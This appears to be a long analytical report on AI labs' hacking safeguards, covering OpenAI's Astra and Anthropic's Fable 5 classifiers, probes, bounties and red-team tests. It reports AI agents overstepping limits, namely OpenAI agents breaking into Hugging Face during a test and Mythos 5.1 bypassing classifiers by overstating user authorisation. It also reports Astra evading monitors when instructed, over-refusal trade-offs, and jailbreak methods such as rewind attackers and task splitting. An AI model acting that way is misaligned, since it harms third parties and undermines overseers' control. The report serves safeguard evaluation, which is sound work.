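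But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than 59% by dropping approaches that fail and refining those that come close. Strikes and bans lower the attacker's chances by limiting how many attempts an account can make.

OpenAI ran a second test that is closer to this situation. Its attackers talk with the model over several turns and change their strategy in response to its answers. For a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models here too, although these attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This is better evidence of robustness than the 91.5%, because a real attacker also adapts and needs only one success.

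An unsafe reply also has to get past the monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 41% of the jailbreak prompts, and the monitor missed 19.4% of the cases in its own test. If the two layers failed independently, about 8% of attempts would get past both (0.41 × 0.194). With the same monitor behind a model that misses 8.5%, the share would fall to 1.6%. This calculation only illustrates how the layers combine, because the error rates come from different test sets. The true share could be much higher if jailbreaks that work on the model also tend to work on the monitor, which is plausible because both are language models. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol got past both.

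### Malicious, dual-use and harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score 100% on a jailbreak test. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Anthropic's tests of misuse in Claude Code include malicious, dual-use and harmless requests. The model should refuse the malicious requests and carry out the legitimate ones, so refusing more often does not necessarily improve its results. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones (over-refusal).

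That combination could mean that the model became better at recognising attacks, or just more cautious about everything that looks like hacking. Caution alone can produce both changes, as raising the penalty from nine points to 99 did in the earlier example. A rise in refusals of malicious requests with no rise in over-refusal would be clear evidence of better judgement. A jailbreak test like OpenAI's cannot provide that evidence, because it contains no legitimate requests.

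OpenAI separately measures how much the safeguards hinder defenders. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be used in an attack, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Security teams use these demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so almost all of these teams would need the looser limits that OpenAI offers verified defenders through Daybreak Blue. Before the launch, OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt even long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

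### What a request does not reveal

Even a model that applied its policy perfectly would help some attackers, because it has to judge requests from the conversation alone. GTG-1002 exploited this in 2025 by splitting its intrusions into small tasks. Writing a script to test whether a server responds, or to sort the contents of a database, is routine programming, so a model that refused every such task would be useless for ordinary work. But a model that accepts these tasks can contribute to an attack without ever receiving a request that its policy forbids.

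OpenAI assesses the risk of an operation as a whole, and its threat model includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Monitoring across conversations can link some of those steps, but it works best when they all come from one account.

Attackers can also falsely claim to have authority, as GTG-1002 did. Training the model to accept such claims would let attackers get help just by making one, but training it to reject them would turn away professional testers who have the owner's permission. The model cannot learn from more training whether a particular user has that permission, so someone has to check it outside the conversation. Verified access does part of this by establishing who the user is, although a thief can still take over a verified account.

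The model also has no access to what an attacker does from other accounts. Business accounts present the reverse problem, because thousands of people may send requests through a single account. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. However, a malicious business has little reason to supply accurate identifiers.

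### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond a test they were taking and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had asked them to. The agents were working on difficult problems in ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI was running the test without its production safeguards.

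Here the assignment was legitimate, but the agents pursued it by unauthorised means. Refusal training of the kind described so far is meant to stop users with harmful aims, so a model can be very good at refusing criminals and still behave badly when an honest user gives it a task it cannot solve.

OpenAI says, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, and relevant to customers, who use the models with those safeguards on. It is less reassuring about testing, because a lab has to remove the safeguards to find out what a model can do, as AISI did with Zero Energy, so the most dangerous experiments run without them. The safeguards might also have prevented the incident by blocking the exploit work that ExploitGym requires, which would not show that they can detect an agent leaving its assigned target.

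OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the incident, but the incident delayed the model. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation of its systems and expanded monitoring. It kept certain larger runs for future versions on hold longer, and restarted the big run that it had paused on 28 August.

OpenAI then built a test to see whether its models would do something similar. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which was off limits to the model. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden location in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps built to resemble this test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised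 actions in other tasks, so the result suggests that this training carried over. The test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI cautions that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions to customers' use when it released the model. The monitor can pause or end a task if the agent seems to be exceeding the user's instructions, but it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The monitor also relies partly on Astra's reasoning being informative, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded.

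## Claude Fable 5: classifiers that screen every exchange

Anthropic built much of the defence for its strongest model into classifiers that run alongside it. On 9 June 2026, it released the model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. The two have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so without safeguards Fable would be as good at hacking as Mythos. Keeping the safeguards separate from the model lets Anthropic loosen them for trusted defenders without training a second model.

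Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two stages of screening. First, an activation probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal numerical state. Anything it flags goes to a second classifier, a language model trained for this task, and both results determine whether the exchange is blocked.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic first built this kind of filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced the method in February 2025. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. It might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a chemical weapon. A language model writes many example exchanges, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

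The first generation had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Neither classifier saw the whole exchange, and some attackers exploited this by disguising the content so that the reply looked harmless without the prompt.

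*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Serious jailbreaks fell from 19 to 9 per million attempts, but the classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. Splitting the work into two stages reduced this, and the final system adds only about 1% to compute and blocks 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

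Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the new design's benefit, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older two-classifier system would have refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, perhaps their choice of thresholds. The cost saving is much clearer, since the final system costs 3.5% as much to run as that older version.

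In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. These figures come from tests of filters for weapons questions, so they do not apply to hacking. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but thousands of professionals look for software flaws every day.

### How the probe works

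A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to work out what to write next. The activations carry information about what the text means, including whether it seems harmful. A probe reads the activations before the model discards them.

The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

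p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a probability. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the exchange.

Suppose a toy model has three activations, 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and a probe has weights 2, 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The weighted sum plus the constant is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7, which gives a probability of about 67%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe would flag this exchange.

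A real probe does the same with far more numbers, but it still takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would read about 188,000 activations per token and need about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

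Training the probe is harder than running it because each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token so that it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. Many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to score that opening at around 50%, even though it is harmless.

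Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. Training then barely penalizes the probe for scoring an innocent opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes it for a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. Each change reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best.

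In a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about weapons, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

### How the two verdicts combine

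When the probe flags an exchange, it only sends it to the second stage, and the user notices nothing if the second stage clears it. The probe can therefore be oversensitive. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have blocked 0.05% of the total, or about one in 110 of the flagged exchanges.

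The Sonnet 4.5 system combines the second classifier's score with the probe's instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, where both are the raw sums before σ turns them into probabilities. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. The combined score is 0.65, or a probability of about 66%, so a system with a threshold of 50% would block the exchange. If the classifier's score were −3, indicating a lower probability of harm, the combined score would be −0.25, or about 44%, and the system would let the exchange through. Fable also combines the two scores, though its weights and threshold may differ.

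Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. On the red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This is probably because a separate classifier processes only the text, while the probe uses the protected model's internal state as it processes that text. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to control a model's internal state than its output. For the weapons filters, the probe and one small classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers and cost less to run.

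### The same million exchanges, in two stages

The earlier example of 1,000,000 exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, shows what the second stage achieves. Suppose the probe catches 99% of the harmful exchanges and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then blocks 97% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 999,000 |
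| Flagged by the probe | 990 | 49,950 |
| Blocked after the second stage | 960 | 999 |

The whole system blocks 96% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones, and about half its blocks are correct. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, it would block 50 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. The more compute-intensive classifier runs on only 50,940 exchanges, about 5% of the traffic, so it uses about a twentieth of the compute it would need to screen everything.

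The recall of the whole system cannot exceed the probe's. Of the 40 harmful exchanges that get through, ten never reach the second classifier, so improving that classifier would not catch them. If the probe caught only 90% of harmful exchanges, the system would catch at most 90%, even with a perfect second classifier. A lab therefore has good reason to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

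### Training on hacking instead of weapons

To train Fable's classifiers, Anthropic first collected exchanges in which users asked for forbidden help with hacking. It altered these to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. Then, over several rounds, it had automated attackers look for ways past the classifiers and added their attacks to the training data.

Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make widespread abuse possible. A test on ExploitBench suggests that the classifiers do well on such tasks. Each run gives an agent up to 300 turns to build an exploit for one of 41 known browser flaws. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%.

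The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the 99.3% is recall per run, and many individual turns passed without a flag. A flag at that point may be early enough for exploits that take hundreds of turns, especially if the agent spends its first turns reading code and setting up tools. It might come too late for an attack that a very capable model could finish in 20 turns. The agent in this test also worked openly on an exploit, so the result does not measure how well the classifiers catch an attacker who disguises the work.

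### Fallback to Claude Opus 4.8

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's web, desktop or mobile apps, the app automatically sends it to the company's latest Opus model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a block by default, with a code giving the reason. They can then send the request to another model themselves, or they can choose to have Anthropic do so automatically.

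Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument at the launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than no answer. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore makes false positives less disruptive for users, which allows Anthropic to use a more sensitive classifier than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

The classifiers also limit what attackers gain from Fable 5. They fired consistently in every hacking test Anthropic ran, so Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. How much this holds an attacker back depends on the task. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws from a description, the unrestricted Mythos 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 78.1%. The gap was much larger on ExploitBench, which divides building an exploit into 16 milestones. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones, Opus 4.8 reached 40%,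 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 34%.

An attacker who triggers the fallback to Opus 4.8 gains nothing over someone who chose that model in the first place, but Opus 4.8 is itself capable at hacking. It has its own safeguards, which Anthropic loosens for verified customers. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used only Opus or smaller models.

Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback model when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, although the newer Opus 5 was available. On ExploitBench, the unrestricted Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 12.6 milestones, compared with 10.8 for Mythos 5 and 5.6 for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore withhold more capability than they did in June, both from attackers and from people flagged by mistake.

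Some of these people are not doing security work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because tasks unrelated to hacking triggered its hacking safeguards. Fallback can also leave a user with a model that is easier to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model.

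### Four categories of use

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after being withdrawn for about two and a half weeks, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. The list sorts hacking-related requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security software; sending stolen data out of a network | Blocked |
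| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; lateral movement; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Blocked until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked |
| Benign use | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; responding to an incident; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allowed, apart from false positives |

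Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Professional testers sometimes have to evade security software or copy data out of a network to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway, because the techniques can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

High-risk dual use covers much of the routine work of penetration testers, who are paid to break into clients' systems. Anthropic acknowledges that only context separates this work from a crime. A classifier cannot check that context, so Fable 5 blocks the whole category for everyone. This makes classification much easier, because the classifier only has to recognise exploit development, not infer the motive behind it. Legitimate testers have to use another model, and at launch Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 with verified access.

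The rule on finding flaws was the hardest to apply. Anthropic wanted Fable to help people find flaws in their own software, since it considers finding and reporting flaws a net benefit to defenders. But it also wanted Fable to withhold any flaw so complex that only Fable or a top expert could find it. It usually becomes clear only after the search whether a flaw is that hard to find, and the request may be the same either way. The boundary also shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model.

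These classifiers do not cover some related activities, including scams without malware, cheating in games, automated purchases and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not regard others as harmful.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, covers much of the low-risk dual use category and some of the benign use category, so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked.

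In the example of a million exchanges, widening the margin means lowering the second stage's threshold. Suppose that stage then blocks 99% of the harmful exchanges it receives instead of 97%, and 6% of the harmless ones instead of 2%. The system catches 980 harmful exchanges instead of 960, but it blocks 2,997 harmless ones instead of 999. It wrongly blocks about 100 more harmless exchanges for each additional harmful one it catches, which is worthwhile only if a missed exchange could do serious harm.

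The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request past the classifiers only if the request was already close to the blocking threshold. With a wide margin, the requests closest to the threshold are probably harmless, so the attacker gains very little. Getting help with ransomware would take a much stronger jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users, but it let the company make the rest of the model's abilities generally available. Anthropic also admitted favouring robustness and coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner. The margin grew again when the model returned in July with an added classifier aimed at one reported technique. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and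 debugging.

A margin like this can shrink as the classifiers improve. Anthropic used the same approach for biology, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update after which the biology classifier triggers on far fewer harmless requests.

### Source code and compiled programs

Fable 5.1 has a simpler rule on finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the code that programmers write. It still blocks looking for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship their software. Opus 5 already had the same rule for source code.

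Defenders usually have the source code of the software they maintain. Someone who has only the binary is more likely to be an outsider, and Anthropic considers searching binaries the more common technique among attackers. The new rule is also much easier for a classifier to apply, because the exchange normally shows whether the agent is working on source code or a binary, and the classifier no longer has to estimate how hard a flaw would be for other models to find.

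The rule only roughly separates attackers from honest users. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, and anyone can read its source code, so Fable 5.1 will help attackers look for flaws in it too. The rule also blocks some honest users, such as a hospital that wants to check a product whose manufacturer keeps the source code secret.

Anthropic's capability tests suggest that the concession on source code gives attackers little they did not already have. In one test, models looked for unknown flaws in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The larger model, Mythos 5.1, was better at turning flaws into exploits, which Fable 5.1 still blocks. Given known crashes in Firefox, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

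Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Even so, its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, partly because of the new rule and partly because Anthropic reduced false positives on work such as secure coding and incident response. They are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

In Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught practically everything. A score this high is hard to interpret, because the test may have become too easy. Anthropic also tested the classifiers on real traffic in which users were looking for flaws, and Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5 had. But Anthropic drew this sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the test cannot measure how much those probes overlook.

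Anthropic kept Fable and Mythos as separate versions in 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the two still differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and hacking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial security work can now apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, through the company's verification programme.

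### The cryptanalysis rule of December 2026

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic extended the safeguards to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* attributes the change to the fast-growing mathematical abilities of advanced models. The company now forbids customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* reported that the policy took effect immediately.

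The new classifiers run on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They cover attacks on today's standard cryptographic algorithms, the replacements designed to withstand quantum computers, and the design of secure communication protocols. Programmers can still add encryption to an app, look for bugs in encryption code and replace outdated settings. Anthropic expects the classifiers to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus.

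This block also applies to verified customers, unlike the one on penetration testing. The difference makes sense, because a client can permit a tester to break into its own network, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who relies on a common encryption standard. A new way to break that standard would threaten all of them, even if an honest researcher found it.

False positives are most likely to affect mathematicians and cryptographers. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may block the design of new encryption, along with some work in number theory and computational complexity theory. Designing secure encryption involves trying to break it, so the classifiers could slow some of the research that would improve it. The low share of affected sessions is a poor measure of this problem because very few users do such work.

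### What the classifiers miss

Fable's classifiers judge each conversation separately, so they can miss an attack spread over many. In the ExploitBench runs, the agent did all its work in one conversation, and the evidence built up until a classifier flagged it. If attackers split the work among several agents, as GTG-1002 did, or among several accounts, each conversation may contain too little evidence to justify a block. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the classifiers would still lack the evidence and would block even more ordinary programming. Catching such an attack requires offline monitoring.

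Whether an exchange is harmful sometimes depends on facts that aren't in its text. Anthropic prohibits sending stolen data to a device that the data's owner doesn't control, but copying files to cloud storage is routine administration if the files belong to the person copying them. Log analysis is on the list of benign uses, although an intruder may also want to read a victim's logs. Because the classifiers block all high-risk dual use, they don't need these facts for the most dangerous techniques, but the problem remains for the ordinary tasks that an intrusion also requires.

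Timing also limits the classifiers. They check the prompt first and then the reply as the model writes it, so a flag stops everything that follows but cannot retract what the user has already received. In a long task, this may include many turns of useful work by the stronger model.

The model being screened can also work around the classifiers. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the agent had bypassed safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related ones made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the agent was always trying to complete the user's task. An agent working for an attacker could do the same, because a classifier that relies on the text of a conversation can be misled by an agent that exaggerates its permission.

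## How testers tried to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable, and it planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. It tested the classifiers with its own automated attacks, a private contest, a public contest and several groups of outside specialists, and it reported most of the results at the launch in June 2026.

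Many of the testers used the same set of realistic hacking tasks, which included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that models as good as its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker failed, the safeguards had probably stopped the attempt. The tasks measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but because they are fairly easy, they reveal less about the advanced attacks that only a model like Fable can carry out.

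### The two bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Anthropic ran two with Gray Swan, a company that hosts contests in attacking AI models. Verified participants attacked Fable 5 itself in a private bounty, while the public bounty used Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable's. In both, participants worked inside Claude Code and could write the model's standing instructions and consult other models, but the model under attack had to do all the important thinking.

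By 5 June, four days before the launch, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two succeeded, each unblocking a single task from among the simpler ones that also have legitimate uses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The private bounty had received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

The participants had less freedom than a real attacker. They had no access to the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind the conversation and try something else after a block. The private bounty was short and required participants to prove who they were, which kept the number of attempts on Fable itself low.

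The public bounty used a stand-in model, Opus 4.8, which adds another uncertainty. Both models had the same second-stage classifier, but a probe reads the internal state of one model, so Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. Although it used the same data, the two probes may miss different things.

Anthropic later switched the private bounty to hourly pay, partly because it was so hard that participants might have lost interest. A contest that pays only for success gives people little reason to continue after repeated failures, so some participants may have stopped well before they ran out of ideas. That would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

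### What zero successes in 2,000 tries would prove

Suppose that every try has the same chance p of succeeding and that the tries are independent. The chance that all 2,000 fail is then (1 − p)^2000. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

The result would therefore put the success rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three sets the upper limit at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. For universal jailbreaks in the public bounty, where n is about 100,000, it gives 0.003%.

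At a success rate of 0.15%, an attacker would succeed about once in 670 tries. A program could easily make that many attempts, though a person would find it tedious. The true rate could be far lower, but 2,000 tries are too few to establish that.

The attempts were also not independent. The public bounty averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations on something that had just failed. More variations of an approach that cannot work provide almost no new information. Suppose the 2,000 private submissions came from 40 people who each tried one approach 50 times, and that all variations of an approach succeed or fail together. The sample then contains only 40 independent approaches. Zero successes would rule out a success rate above about 7% per approach, compared with 0.15% per attempt if all 2,000 were independent.

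Skilled attackers also improve as they go, because they learn from each block what to change. Their chance of success may be close to zero on the first day and substantial on the fifth. A thousand people who each spend an hour are therefore a much weaker test than ten experts who each spend 100 hours, though both groups work 1,000 hours in total. Anthropic published the number of attempts but not how the work was divided among participants, so the bounties provide little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a persistent expert.

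### The automated attacker

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that did not have the participants' handicaps, using a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests. In each run, it tried to get a target model to complete one of the short hacking tasks. It could use up to 400 turns, and after a block it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again.

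The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. That may be right, but the company did not say which tasks the attacker completed.

The difference in effort largely explains why the automated attacker succeeded in 5% of runs while all 2,000 submissions to the private bounty failed. If each submission counts as one turn, 2,000 submissions equal only five runs of 400 turns. With a 5% chance of success per run, the probability that all five fail is 0.95^5, or 77%. So the bounty would probably have failed even if Fable 5 was as vulnerable as it was in the automated test. A bounty of this size could still have exposed safeguards as weak as Opus 4.8's, because at a 57% chance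 of success per run, the probability of five failures is only about 1.5%. The comparison is rough because a submission could contain several prompts, but it suggests that the automated test was more sensitive.

Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 when Fable blocked them, so they may have been able to complete more of these tasks than Fable's low score of 5% suggests.

An automated attacker is useful because a lab can repeat the same attack on every new model. But the attack is only as inventive as the model running it, and Opus 4.7 was weaker than the model it attacked. A real attacker could combine a stronger model with human expertise.

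### What the expert testers achieved

AISI attacked the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards with manual and automated methods and had cybersecurity experts probe them. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes took several malicious steps in a row, but they could not reliably get the model to complete a long task.

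The classifiers held up better on long agentic tasks than on single questions, which makes sense because Anthropic gave long agentic tasks extra weight in training.

AISI described these findings as interim. It had little time for testing, had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, and was already modifying the attack in ways that might make it work on those tasks. The testing was still under way when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's September robustness results for Fable 5.1 include nothing further from AISI, so they do not show whether the modified attack eventually worked.

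Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tested the same launch version. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection. The partner also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none of them helped. AISI's testers, by contrast, got answers to similar single questions within a few hours.

The likely explanation is that the partner's public jailbreaks did not change during testing, while AISI's testers developed a new one and could adjust it as they went. A lab can also collect public jailbreaks and train its classifiers on them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this explanation. It covers hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on the two models, with 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories of harm. Three other models judged each apparent success by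 majority vote. The safeguards stopped nearly all attempts that relied on fixed disguises, and most attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's responses. The study's overall success rates would not apply here because it covered many kinds of harm besides hacking, but both sets of tests show the same pattern.

Three companies mainly tested the stand-in, which was Opus 4.8 behind safeguards like Fable's. Trajectory Labs achieved the most. It got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, which was one of the harder tasks. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none of them worked on other tasks.

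Trajectory Labs then spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that AISI had published in February 2026 to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The team got answers to some single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging for Anthropic, though the attack's inventors might have achieved more in the same time.

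10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware, using a variety of established techniques, and failed. It noticed that the classifiers reacted to suspicious words and also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its parts had appeared together. ALICE, the third company, could not get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks, though it found that the safeguards blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

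Anthropic's expectation of several days was about right, because the experts who made progress needed days and got partial or narrow results. But a few days is not long for a criminal group or an intelligence agency, so the safeguards also depend on how soon Anthropic notices and blocks a working jailbreak. Since July 2026, Anthropic has accepted reports of possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies.

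### The tests of Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran an improved version of the automated attack, which it calls rewind-attacker. The attacker again had 400 calls to the target model, was told when it had been blocked and could rewind. Each task ran in an isolated environment, and a program checked whether the attacker had reached a specific goal. In one task, the goal was to encrypt a victim's files and contact a server the attacker controlled. Other tasks involved stealing data on a large scale, exploiting known flaws and building programs that copy themselves.

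Since June, Anthropic had removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, strengthened the isolation, and started using a newer model to detect runs that had passed the check by cheating. It also ran the test eight times per model to reduce the effect of luck. Because the tasks had changed, the June scores could not be compared with new ones, so Anthropic reran the test on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

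That result is better than it may appear, because the underlying model had become considerably better at building exploits. But the test measures how often attackers succeed, not how much harm they can then do. If both versions let through the same share of attacks, the newer one is the greater risk because a successful attacker gets a more capable model.

Anthropic also ran the test on Opus 5. It says that model's safeguards match Fable 5's, except that they allow users to look for flaws in source code. Tests of Opus 5 therefore add to the evidence on Fable 5's safeguards, though the reservation about separate probes that applied to the public bounty applies here too.

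Trajectory Labs returned for about 74 hours of testing and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its tasks required working exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the 11 transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had mostly given help that its policy allows. In one session, the model found and fixed a flaw. Six others produced no working exploit. The remaining four did, but only after the testers brought in a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have gotten similar results on their own.

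Whether these four sessions count as failures depends on what the safeguards are for. If they are meant to deny attackers uplift, Anthropic's argument is sound as long as the weaker model could have done the work alone. Anthropic said it expected this but did not report testing it. It could settle the question by giving the same testers the same four tasks and the same amount of time, with only the weaker model. If they succeeded as often and as quickly as before, Fable provided no meaningful uplift.

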